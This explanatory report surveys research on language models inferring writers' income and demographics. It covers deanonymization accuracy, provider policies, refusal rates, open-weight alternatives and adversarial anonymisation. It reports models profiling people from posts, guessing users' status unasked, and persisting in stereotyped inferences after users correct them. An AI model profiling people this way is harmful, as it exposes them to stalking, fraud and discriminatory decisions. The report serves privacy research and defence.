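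Language models are less reliable when they judge residents than when they predict facts about places. *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models predicted objective facts about regions reasonably well but rated wealthier regions higher for intelligence and work ethic. Someone who asks a model to describe the people of a poor neighbourhood may get that prejudice along with the income figure.

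### Starting from a name

Re-identifying a pseudonymous writer can also reveal their neighbourhood's income, even if their posts contain no clues about place. Somebody who knows who the writer is may find their address in a public record and use it to look up the neighbourhood's income.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models can do the first part. The best result was 68% recall (the share of people matched correctly) at 90% precision, while the best older method had almost no recall.

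The closest test to this situation used 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent to identify each person. It named 226 of them (67%) correctly, and about one in ten of the names it gave was wrong. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

In other tests, the result depended heavily on the setting. When the researchers matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55% with about 89,000. At the same precision, recall was only 8.5% for Reddit users who discussed films in different communities, ranging from 3.1% for those who had mentioned one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. The Reddit tests matched two parts of the same person's posts, which does not by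 itself produce a name.

Lermen and colleagues warn that their figures may overstate recall for ordinary users. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page have made little effort to stay anonymous, and their posts may reveal more than those of people trying to hide. Finding an address adds another chance of error, since people move and different people can have the same name.

When it works, though, this route gives a more precise location than almost any remark about a train. It may also make the neighbourhood figure unnecessary, because a LinkedIn page usually lists a job, which can be a better guide to the person's own pay than the area's median income.

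A ZIP code inferred to estimate a writer's neighbourhood income can also help to identify the writer. Lermen and colleagues cite an older finding that ZIP code, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87% of Americans.

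## How often the guesses are right about real people

Researchers score income inference by comparing each guess with a ground truth, the answer they treat as correct. Hardly any of the tests described so far used people's actual income as the ground truth. GPT-4's 62.5% on Reddit users measured agreement with human readers, and the AUC of 0.70 for French Twitter users was based on the median income of the area around each user's home.

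### What counts as the right answer

| Ground truth | Where it comes from | What a high score does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' labels | People read the posts and record what they infer | That the writers would confirm the answers |
| Synthetic profiles | A model invents people and writes posts in character | That real people leave the same clues |
| Occupation averages | Typical pay for the job in a user's profile | That the model can tell a well-paid accountant from a badly paid one |
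| Census medians | The official figure for the area around a user's home | That the model knows what the user earns |
| Self-reports | A survey asks people directly | That the model would do as well on people who don't answer surveys |

Census medians are the right standard for checking guesses about neighbourhood income, but a poor one for personal income. Self-reports come closest to personal income, although people can misremember or round what they earn. Few studies have self-reports because they are expensive to collect. The Facebook study by Matz and colleagues had them, and its model trained on status updates predicted income with an R² of only about 0.17.

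Accuracy scores also depend on the number of possible answers. *AccretionLink* (2026), which uses the invented people of SynthPAI, merges "high" and "very high" incomes into one level. A guess that confuses the two then counts as correct, so the score can rise even if the inferences are no better.

### The people nobody could label

Staab and colleagues could score GPT-4's income guesses for only 40 of the 520 Reddit accounts, those whose income a reader had inferred with some confidence. The 62.5% accuracy is therefore not the chance that GPT-4 correctly guesses a random Reddit user's income, and it does not show how many users are exposed.

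The readers themselves rated most of the 40 cases as easy, giving 31 of them one of the two lowest difficulty scores out of five. Ten got the lowest score, which usually means the text more or less contains the answer.

A reader and a model can also make the same mistake. If a well-paid lawyer jokes about living on instant noodles, both may answer "low income", and the test counts that as a success.

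The models saw only the text of the posts, while the study's readers also saw forum names such as "Houston" and needed them to infer 51 of the labels across all attributes. GPT-4 got many of these 51 right. It may also have been right about some people whose posts gave the readers no clues, but nobody could score those guesses.

If 7.7% of a website's million accounts revealed as much as those 40 did, 77,000 people would be exposed, and GPT-4 would put about 48,000 of them in the right income group. The share across a whole website is probably lower, because Staab and colleagues took comments only from 381 forums where they expected personal details.

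The study supports the claim that many people are exposed, but not that a model can infer most people's incomes. If an attacker prompts a model to give an income, it will usually give one for the other 923,000 accounts too, and the attacker won't know which 77,000 to trust.

### One post or one conversation

Tests against people's own survey answers have produced much weaker results, at least when the model has little text to work from. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) asked three models to infer nine attributes, including income, from single Twitter posts averaging 92 characters. The 10,000 posts came from 1,000 people who had answered a survey.

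For every attribute, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to guess for at least 76% of posts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered, but for income and five other attributes it did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer. For income, that answer was $30,000 to $60,000, which 30% of respondents reported.

*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) argues that researchers need a baseline to distinguish a real loss of privacy from an ordinary statistical prediction about the population.

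A whole conversation did not help much either. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, asked the model Kimi K2.6 to guess seven attributes of volunteers from 75 countries, based on single conversations the volunteers had held with chatbots. It did better than always giving the most common answer on only two attributes, gender and English proficiency. Income was not tested, but on education, the closest attribute to it, Kimi scored 33.0, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 59.7. Kimi might have done better with extended reasoning, which the researchers had switched off to save money.

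*When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) used the advertisements that 891 people had seen online, and found that a model's wrong guesses about their age and income were typically within one or two brackets of the truth. This is less impressive than it sounds, because with five brackets, a program that always chose the middle one would never be off by more than two.

### 1,057 donated ChatGPT histories

A chatbot company has many conversations from the same user. Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for their paper *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. The participants came from Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks, and stated their age, gender and country.

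The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.3 to remove messages in which users described themselves, such as "As a 25 year old woman, what should I do?" They then used the same model to guess each user's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages, so the guessing step was no better at spotting self-descriptions than the filtering step.

| Attribute | Correct from first 5% of history | Correct from full history | Always giving the commonest answer |
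|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 58.6% | 81.1% | 43.1% |
| Gender | 72.8% | 76.1% | 65.9% |
| Age group (four options) | 43.4% | 52.0% | 40.1% |

Removing self-descriptions clearly did not make the histories anonymous, but Zaman and Garimella report no scores for the unfiltered histories, so readers can't tell how much the removal helped. Guessing the country may also have been easier than it looks, because writing in Portuguese is a strong sign of living in Brazil, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the researchers removed place names.

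The gender score combines very different results for men and women. Llama correctly identified 623 of the 697 men (89%) but only 181 of the 360 women (50%). It classified 165 women as men and gave no usable answer for the other 14, while it classified only 56 men as women.

Age was the hardest attribute to infer. Llama put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right group. A conventional classifier trained on the same population did nearly as well on age overall, with an F1 of 0.48 against Llama's 0.51 (averaged over the age groups in proportion to their size).

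Zaman and Garimella also measured how much of a history Llama needed before it settled on the right answer. For gender, the median was 5% for men and 20% for women. This difference does not show that men reveal their gender sooner, because a program that answered "male" for everybody would be right about every man from the first message.

A smaller test covered income, which the main test did not. For 212 of the Indian participants, Llama guessed which of four monthly income brackets each person was in, from under 20,000 rupees to 100,000 or more. Its F1 score was 0.56 using their ChatGPT messages and 0.62 using their Google searches. Zaman and Garimella don't report how many people were in each bracket, so these scores could be better or worse than those from always guessing the most common bracket.

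A chatbot company can also learn more than the filtered histories suggest, because it has the unfiltered ones. Llama classed about 25,000 of the 1.24 million original messages as containing personal disclosures about wealth or salary, so the company may not need to infer those users' finances.

### Guessing from a username

Some language models can browse the web, so an attacker may not have to collect the posts. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models only the names of X (formerly Twitter) accounts and asked about their owners.

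The accounts came from a 2018 survey by Mosleh, Pennycook and colleagues, reported in *Cognitive reflection correlates with behavior on Twitter* (2021). Its 1,901 participants were all volunteers from an online research panel, and 1,384 of their accounts were still available under the same name.

| Attribute | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Age group (four options) | 72% | 90% |
| Gender | 78% | 79% |
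| Social class (three options) | 88% | 65% |
| Political orientation (three options) | 59% | 42% |

The 88% for social class may be weak evidence that a username is enough to reveal someone's economic position, because Alizadeh and colleagues merged three of the survey's five classes (lower-middle, middle and upper-middle) into one. Only people who had called themselves "lower class" or "upper class" remained outside it. The paper doesn't give the size of the merged group. If it contained 90% of the participants, answering "middle" every time would have been right more often than GPT-4o.

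The age score has a similar problem. One of the four groups covered ages 25 to 64, and the median age in the original survey was 33, so most participants were probably in that group.

Small changes to the request also had large effects. The researchers tried six versions that differed in wording and in whether they gave a username or a link. GPT-4o's score for social class ranged from 76% to 90%, and o3's from 18% to 65%. If o3 had based its answers on clear signs of class in the accounts, its score should not have varied so much between versions.

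Mosleh and colleagues had also recorded each participant's income on a ten-step scale, relative to other people in the same country. Alizadeh and colleagues did not use this measure, although testing the models on it would have shown more about how well the models guess income.

The researchers also created 48 X accounts for invented people and used GPT-4o to write their posts. X suspended 21 of the accounts, leaving only the name and profile picture visible, but the models still guessed the owners' attributes. Another model, Mistral, answered the questions but, when asked to explain its answers, replied that it could not look at individual accounts.

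### Knowing when to answer "unknown"

A profiler that guesses about everybody gives an attacker many wrong answers along with the right ones. It is more useful if it also shows which answers to trust.

A profiler is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the guesses it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes calibration from two measures of a system that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

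Suppose a fraudster wants to find high earners among 10,000 accounts, and 1,000 of the owners are high earners, a base rate of 10%. All the figures in this example are invented. One profiler has to label every account "high" or "not high". Another answers "high" only when it is confident, and "unknown" otherwise.

| | Must always answer | May answer "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| High earners labelled "high" | 600 | 200 |
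| Other people labelled "high" | 900 | 50 |
| Share of "high" labels that are right | 40% | 80% |

The cautious profiler labels only 250 of the 10,000 accounts as high earners (2.5% coverage) and is wrong about 50 of them (20% selective risk). It misses 800 of the 1,000 high earners. But the fraudster can now focus on those 250 accounts, knowing that four in five belong to high earners, so the 200 high earners it finds are in more danger from it than from the other profiler.

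The example also shows that a profiler can do harm even if always giving the most common answer would be more accurate. The profiler that always answers is right about 600 high earners and 8,100 other people, which is 87% of the total, while answering "not high" every time would score 90%. Yet people the profiler labels "high" are four times as likely to be high earners as people picked at random. Single posts and conversations may therefore leak some information, even though most of the individual guesses based on them were poor.

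The reliability of a label depends on how common the trait is in the group, as well as on the model. In the ChatGPT study, about a third of the users were women, and 76% of the people Llama classified as women were women. If an attacker used Llama on a forum with 100 women and 900 men, and it made errors at the same rates, it would correctly classify about 50 of the women and wrongly classify about 72 of the men as women. Only 41% of its "female" labels would then be right. A confidence score that was accurate for the study's users would be far too high for the forum's.

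Few published tests measure how reliably language models abstain from guessing about people when they should. *Conf-Profile* (2025), which describes a system for profiling users, reports that, as expected, a higher confidence threshold makes the guesses more precise but leaves more of the correct answers unfound. AutoProfiler, the system built by Du and colleagues, gave 98% of its inferences a confidence score of 4 or 5 out of 5, so its scores can do little to separate good guesses from bad ones.

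Zaman and Garimella, like Alizadeh and colleagues, told the models to choose attributes such as gender from a fixed list that did not include "unknown", so their results include guesses that a careful attacker would throw away. Pagan and colleagues let models decline, but they had too few answers from GPT-4o mini and Gemini to tell whether the posts those models answered were easier than the ones they declined.

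### When the guess is wrong

A wrong guess can harm the person it is about, even though it may keep the true fact private. Errors are also more common for some groups than others. In the test on single posts, Claude's accuracy on race was 79%, the same as the share of respondents who were White. It was right for 96% of White authors, but only 17% of Black authors and 22% of Hispanic authors.

Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the explanations that Llama gave for its guesses and found four recurring stereotypes. Llama treated technical topics as a sign of being male, technical skill as a sign of living in the West, fluent English as a sign of living in the United States, and modern interests as a sign of youth. A model's explanation doesn't always give the real reason for its answer, but Llama's errors about country fit the same pattern. Llama named the wrong country for about 190 people, and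 for 113 of them it chose the United States or Britain. It placed only 53% of the Pakistani users in Pakistan.

When Llama guessed income from people's Google searches, it often put well-paid people in the second-lowest bracket, because they too search for directions, entertainment and help with their children's homework. It sometimes put students and poorer people too high when they looked up expensive goods or professional certificates, since searches can reflect what people hope to earn.

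How much an error matters depends on how the guess is used. Chen and colleagues asked language models to recommend places for people with different incomes. Customers spent 116.8% more per visit at the places suggested for people earning $200,000 or more than at those suggested for people earning under $25,000. Some of this is useful personalisation, but a model that mistook a cleaner for a high earner could send her to restaurants that cost more than twice as much.

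A wrong guess can do more harm when a company uses inferred attributes to decide who sees an offer of credit, a job or a home, a use that worries Zaman and Garimella. Someone who never sees the advertisement can't know that a wrong guess was the reason, and has little chance of correcting it unless the law provides a way to do so.

A correct census figure for a neighbourhood can cause the same trouble if somebody treats it as personal income. A healthcare assistant who rents a spare room in one of England's richest areas would look like a high earner to a charity deciding whom to tell about its hardship fund, so she would not hear about it.

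Chatbots can treat people differently for reasons other than a guess about who they are. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salaries to real conversations and compared the answers that three models gave. Where the average recommended salary differed reliably between groups of users, the gap between the most distant groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Between individual conversations, the recommendation could differ by up to $20,000. The topic of the conversation predicted the models' advice better than the user's age, gender or other characteristics did, so a person might be told to ask for less money because their earlier messages were about travel.

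## Can refusals block the inference?

A refusal is a model's declining to carry out a request. If refusals are to block income inference, four things have to be true:

1. The model, or other software the provider runs, can recognise a request to profile someone.
2. The model declines the requests it recognises.
3. The person asking has no other way to get the estimate.
4. Once the model has declined, the information goes unused.

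If any of these is false, refusals won't block every inference. They might still make inference rarer or harder, and that weaker claim is easier to defend.

### What the providers prohibit

Someone has to decide which requests are forbidden before a model can recognise them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish rules for their users, and these rules differ in what they forbid.

OpenAI has the broadest rule. Its *Usage policies* (2026) bar attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". The list of uses that are never allowed includes classifying people by their behaviour or personal traits, such as by "inferring sensitive attributes". OpenAI does not define "sensitive", so it is unclear whether income counts. The list makes an exception for consent in its item on facial recognition databases but not in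 its item on classification, so the classification item, read literally, would stop users from asking what their own posts reveal. OpenAI presumably does not intend this.

Whether Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows this inference depends largely on the user's purpose. Users may not unmask pseudonymous people or compile dossiers on individuals "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". The policy also bans inferring traits such as religion and political opinions, but only from biometric data, and income is not on the list. It exempts aggregated or anonymised analysis and apps whose users have opted in, provided they don't serve a banned purpose. Another clause applies even when users mean no harm. It bans tracking a person without consent by monitoring their online activities, even through data collected earlier. It is debatable whether a single guess about income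 from someone's old posts counts as tracking.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no rule about profiling or inferring attributes. The closest clauses ban content that tracks or monitors people without their consent, and the use of personal data without legally required consent. Google may make exceptions for scientific and educational work.

These rules govern what users may do, but a model may well answer a request that breaks them. Some permitted requests are also blocked, and Anthropic warns that a block does not by itself mean a user has violated the policy.

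### One request from four people

Suppose four people each paste forum posts into a language model and type "Estimate this writer's income and list the clues". The first is a sociologist sorting 2,000 forum members by class to study how people talk about debt. The second wrote the posts herself and wants to know what they give away. The third is a landlord choosing between applicants, and the fourth is a stalker looking for an ex-partner. The table gives a plausible reading of how the rules apply to each.

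| Who asks | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociologist | Possibly barred, if income is "sensitive" | Allowed if the analysis is aggregated or anonymised | Probably allowed, with a possible exception for science |
| The writer herself | Barred only on a literal reading | Allowed | Allowed |
| Landlord | Barred without the applicant's authorisation, if income is "private or sensitive" | May count as tracking; ranking applicants requires human review and disclosure | No specific ban on the guess; an automated rejection requires human supervision |
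| Stalker | Barred | Barred | Barred |

The requests differ in who is asking, whether the writer has agreed and what will happen to the answer. None of that has to appear in the text. A user may explain the purpose, but the model usually can't check the explanation.

If a stalker and a sociologist submit the same text, a model will refuse them at the same rate. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 such requests, 100 of them from people who mean harm. Refusing half of all requests stops 50 harmful ones and 4,950 harmless ones. A better filter, which uses the rest of the conversation, might stop 80% of the harmful requests and only 5% of the harmless ones. It would then refuse 80 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones, so 86% of its refusals would still be of harmless requests. These numbers are invented, but whenever harmful requests are rare, most refusals will be of harmless requests unless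 the filter is extremely accurate.

Refusals can block legitimate uses. The writer checking her own posts would not find out which ones to delete. Staab and colleagues suggest using language models' understanding of text to build better anonymisation tools. Such a tool has to find the clues to someone's income before it can remove them, so a model that always refused to look for them would be useless for this.

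Providers also want their models to discuss facts about groups. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for average SAT scores by ethnicity and parents' education, and classes a refusal as a violation. Asking for the median income of a ZIP code is much the same, and a model that refused to answer would be withholding a published statistic.

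Models might also refuse harmless requests from some people more often than from others. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) studied these false refusals in 16 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) by putting 15 different personas in the prompts. The personas did not vary in socioeconomic status, so the study cannot show whether models refuse people who seem poor more often.

### How often models have declined

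The first published refusal rates were very low. When Staab and colleagues asked models in 2023 to profile 520 Reddit users, OpenAI's and Meta's models refused none of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of the Google models' refusals involved comments on sensitive topics such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safety filter. The researchers were not surprised, because work on model safety had focused on offensive or directly harmful answers. They told all four companies about their findings before publishing.

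Some later models refuse far more, at least when given images. In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested over 50 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They invented 40 people, made ten images and a written description for each, and asked questions in English and Chinese. The harder questions required a model to link scattered evidence, such as a face, a document and an address, to the right person.

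| Model | Refused | Overall score | Score on questions it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| QvQ-72B | 9% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Gemini Flash | 4% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-VL | 1% | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 | 0% | 0.84 | 0.85 |

A refusal counts as a failure here, so the overall score is roughly the share of questions answered multiplied by the accuracy on those questions. For GPT-4o, that is 0.61 × 0.92 = 0.56. Its overall score is low because it refused many questions, not because it couldn't make the links. The last column may overstate the ability of models that refuse often, because the questions they refused could have been harder.

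GPT-5 refused 30% of questions at low reasoning effort, 50% at medium and 68% at high. Sun and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes it more careful about privacy. That may be part of the explanation, but at high effort its overall score fell to 0.10. It answered about 32% of the questions, so its accuracy on those would have been only about a third (0.10/0.32), far below the 0.91 in the table. Something besides the counted refusals must have lowered the score, perhaps unfinished replies or refusals that the count missed.

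GPT-5's refusals were also inconsistent across languages. At low effort, it refused 35% of the English questions and 24% of the Chinese ones, but at medium effort it refused more of the Chinese questions (56%) than the English ones (43%).

Rates from this benchmark probably overstate how often a model would refuse to guess income from posts. Its images include faces, identity documents and bank cards, which are more obviously sensitive than a few complaints about trains and rent. Sun and colleagues deliberately left text-only inference out of their study. GPT-5 guessed 68.4% of the invented Reddit users' incomes correctly from text alone, so if the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers, it refused at most 31.6% of those requests.

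The closest evidence for current models and plain text comes from a study of re-identification. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gave the correct username for 31% of 1,258 recent Reddit comments. Asking for a writer's identity is more invasive than asking for an income bracket, yet the models rarely refused. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, refused most often, but still for fewer than 2% of the documents, counting answers that the provider's own filters blocked.

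Fable 5.2 also answered "anonymous" 151 times, mostly because it found too little evidence. Of its 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers, only 50 mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person. A missing answer is therefore weak evidence that a model is protecting anyone. The same is true of the models that declined to guess from most single tweets, since a short tweet often contains no useful evidence.

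Refusal rates also depend on the product. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the Reddit comments (26%) when used through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 of the same comments (1.1%) through the developer interface. The difference probably comes from the instructions or filters around the model, so a published refusal rate may not apply to the same model in another product.

No published test seems to measure how often the models of late 2026 refuse to estimate a writer's income. They rarely refuse to name the writer, so there is little reason to expect them to refuse income estimates often.

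### What someone can use instead

An open-weight model runs on the user's own computer, so no provider can see the request or close the account. Meta's largest Llama 2 model refused no requests and inferred about two thirds of the Reddit attributes correctly. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the open-weight Qwen3-VL had the highest score for linking evidence to people. A version with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 0.871, and a version eight times its size scored 0.874. The smaller version can run on a good laptop.

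An open substitute can be worse at inferring income. On the invented Reddit users, Llama 3 scored 20 percentage points lower than GPT-4 on income with a direct query, a gap that is probably nine people. An attacker who loses access to the best closed model would probably lose some accuracy, but the look-up route depends on location, on which Llama 3 matched GPT-4.

Open-weight models are much weaker substitutes when the task is naming an author. Desai and colleagues tested this on 15,136 confidential peer reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.4% of them, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash managed 5.4%. They tested only one open-weight model, so another might do better. Recognising a writer seems to depend on how much of that person's work a model has seen in training, and the strongest closed models have an advantage that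 is hard to copy at home. If those few models consistently refused to name authors, many people would be harder to identify, at least until open models caught up. Estimating income from a remark about a pay scale, however, needs only general knowledge, which open models already have.

Someone with labelled data doesn't need a language model. A trained classifier sorted French Twitter users by neighbourhood income, and a regression predicted neighbourhood incomes from Nextdoor posts. Neither program can refuse a request. Building one takes more skill than writing a prompt, which a statistics office or a data broker has but a jealous ex-partner probably doesn't.

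But the ex-partner can still read the posts by hand. That takes 13 minutes per account, which is a serious obstacle to profiling a million strangers but wouldn't stop someone obsessed with one person.

### Estimates nobody asked for

A model can refuse a request to estimate a user's status, but it may also make that estimate without being asked. Researchers use the term "implicit personalisation" for a model adapting its answers to what it has inferred about the user. Suppose someone mentions a late handover and a rent rise, then asks which laptop to buy, and the chatbot recommends only refurbished ones. The user might welcome this or find it patronising, but they never asked for an income estimate that the model could have refused to give.

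Researchers can look for these estimates with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states (its internal numbers). They feed the model conversations by users whose status they know, record the hidden states and fit a formula such as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of hidden numbers, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the user is, for example, upper class. With h = (2, 1), w = (0.5, −1) and b = 0.4, w·h + b = 1 − 1 + 0.4 = 0.4, and p is about 0.60. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers.

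Yida Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, extracted estimates of users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of an open-weight model. They built a dashboard that displayed the estimates during a conversation and let users change them. Changing an estimate changed how the chatbot behaved.

A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about class, but the model may not use it. The probe could also be picking up the topic alone, since conversations about yachts differ from conversations about overdue bills. If researchers shift the hidden states in the direction the probe associates with higher status and the answers change, they have better evidence that this information affects the answers.

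Telling a model that its inference is wrong may not stop the inference. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández gave models invented conversations containing stereotypical cues. The models inferred users' demographic groups from those cues, and for some groups they kept doing so even after the user had stated a different identity. Using a probe to shift the models' hidden states towards the stated identity reduced the problem. A provider could do this with its own models, but a user of a closed model can't.

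These studies concerned broad categories of people, and none tested whether a model's hidden states contain an estimate of the user's neighbourhood income. The medical experiment with ZIP codes came closer by comparing a model's answers. Gemini's advice differed between richer and poorer areas without any mention of income. But different answers don't always mean that a model has estimated the user's status. Salary advice, for example, depended more on the topic of the conversation than on who the user was.

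When a model helps users make decisions, OpenAI's Model Spec forbids it to "show preference based on demographic details or protected traits" unless the law or the context requires it. Its example is two identical proofs, one by Mike and one by Maria, which should get the same score. It is unclear whether income counts as a demographic detail. Even if it does, a model could estimate a writer's neighbourhood income without breaking this rule, which only restricts how the model uses the estimate.

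A user can't easily tell whether a model follows such a rule, because a single conversation doesn't show what the model would have told someone else. Testers can find out by changing one detail, such as a name or ZIP code, and comparing the answers over many runs.

A model's refusal also does not prevent the company that runs it from making the inference. A provider that stores the conversation can analyse it with other software, and only its own policies and data-protection law limit what it may do with the result.

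### What refusals can still do

Refusals probably stop some people who are merely curious. Someone who pastes a neighbour's posts into a phone app may give up when the app refuses, rather than install an open-weight model. Nobody seems to have measured how many people give up this way.

Refusals also raise the cost of profiling people in bulk. If each attempt costs c and the model refuses a share r of attempts at random, a completed profile costs

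c / (1 − r)

If refused attempts cost as much as successful ones, a 50% refusal rate would raise AutoProfiler's price per Twitter account from $0.59 to $1.18, and a 90% rate would raise it to $5.90. A human reader costs about $30 per account, so AutoProfiler would remain cheaper until the model refused about 98% of attempts. Refusals at the rates measured so far would therefore do little to reduce its cost advantage, though an attacker who needed a complete list would be missing the accounts the model refused to profile.

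Looking at whole accounts is more promising, because bulk profiling, such as sending the same instruction with the posts of ten thousand strangers, is much easier to spot than a single request. Google uses automated systems and human review to find misuse, according to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Anthropic may warn users, slow their access or suspend them, and OpenAI may cut them off.

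The sociologist with 2,000 forum members would leave a similar pattern, but a provider, unlike a model answering one message, can ask who she is. Anthropic already lets some users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards, and OpenAI approves some otherwise prohibited uses case by case. Neither company lists social research among its examples, but a similar arrangement could work for it. Monitoring also intrudes on privacy, because the provider has to inspect what its users send, including the posts of people who never agreed to any of this.

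A clear published rule may have its greatest effect on businesses. A company that sells tenant screening to landlords, for example, has customers and a contract, and its product stops working if its model provider closes the account. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review any AI ranking of rental applicants and requires the company to tell applicants that AI was involved. Applicants who know this can at least ask what the ranking was based on. The rule doesn't protect applicants from a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers.

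## Can removing or rewriting text block the inference?

Anonymisation means removing or changing parts of a text so that it no longer reveals the writer's identity or characteristics. It happens before any model reads the post, so unlike refusals, it doesn't depend on which model that is. If it worked perfectly, it would stop open-weight models, trained classifiers and human readers from making the inference.

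### Deleting names and places

Commercial anonymisation tools mostly mask certain types of words. In their study of 520 Reddit accounts, Staab and colleagues used a Microsoft tool to replace names, places, organisations, events, dates, ages, numbers, sums of money and words such as "husband" with asterisks. GPT-4 still inferred about 55% of the users' locations correctly, down from about 86% before masking.

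The masking tool misses clues that don't look like names. It would leave "hook turn" in place, for example, although the phrase points to Melbourne. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, a comment by somebody who walked over to see the "left shark" after their final exams. The shark was a costumed dancer at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there.

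The table shows GPT-4's accuracy before and after masking, for each of the researchers' five difficulty levels.

| Difficulty | Correct before masking | Correct after masking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Masking helped most at level 1, where the text more or less contains the answer, and least at level 5. The level 5 percentages match 9 correct guesses out of 13 before masking and 8 after, so masking seems to have prevented just one. Masking helped more at level 4 than this trend would suggest, because those inferences often depended on looking up a name, such as that of a local event, and the tool masks such names.

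### Guess, rewrite, repeat

A language model that can find the clues can also help to remove them. Staab and colleagues built a loop from two models, which they call adversarial anonymisation:

1. The guesser reads the text, infers the writer's attributes and gives its reasons.
2. The rewriter receives the text and those reasons, and changes the passages that gave the writer away.
3. The guesser tries again on the new version. The loop stops when it can no longer infer anything, or after a fixed number of rounds.

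They tested the loop on 426 of the Reddit accounts, with GPT-4 in both roles and as the final attacker. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original text. The Microsoft tool lowered this to 66.3%, three rounds of the loop to 45.3%, and five rounds to 41.6%. When GPT-4 rewrote the text five times without seeing the guesser's reasons, the attacker's accuracy was about ten percentage points higher than with them.

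The loop's output was also much easier to read than text full of asterisks. Fifty people rated invented comments that either the tool or the loop had anonymised. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loop scored 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for keeping the original meaning, while the tool scored 0.38 and 0.47. However, the loop's score for meaning fell with each extra round, from 0.79 after one to 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three.

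The result on location matters most to anyone who wants to look up a neighbourhood's income. After three rounds of rewriting, GPT-4 still identified the country 46.1% of the time, but the city only 1.3% of the time. When the Microsoft tool was used instead, GPT-4 identified the city 24.6% of the time.

The figure of 41.6% is probably a little low, because GPT-4 was checking its own work. Other strong models guessed correctly about four points more often on the text from the fifth round. Some correct guesses also come from stereotypes, which rewriting can't easily prevent. If somebody asks which shade of lipstick to wear, a model will guess that the writer is a woman even after the loop has removed every mention of the writer's sex.

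### Running the loop at home, and sharpening it

Using GPT-4 as an anonymiser means sending the unprotected text to OpenAI. Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, avoided this by training an 8-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a good home computer. Their method, SEAL, uses distillation, or training a small model on the output of a larger one. GPT-4o ran the loop on comments by 275 of the invented people in SynthPAI, and the small model learned from the results how to rewrite a text, guess the writer's attributes and judge how much of the original meaning remained.

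On comments by 25 other invented people, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 39.1% after SEAL rewrote the text once, and to 26.3% after three passes. GPT-4 also scored how well the rewrites kept the original meaning, and that score fell from 0.83 after the first pass to 0.67 after the third. One comment read "Debugging life like it's faulty code!", which suggests a programmer. SEAL changed it to "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!", which removes both the clue to the writer's job and the joke.

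Kim and his co-authors also wrote 500 harder texts, in which the personal information came from context rather than obvious keywords. On these texts, three passes lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 84.6% to 50.5%.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the rewriting more precise in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*. Their system, TRACE-RPS, has two parts that also work separately. One part, TRACE, gives the rewriter a step-by-step account of how the guesser reached its answer and a list of the words that most influenced a model as it prepared to guess. The list comes from the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly it draws on each word.

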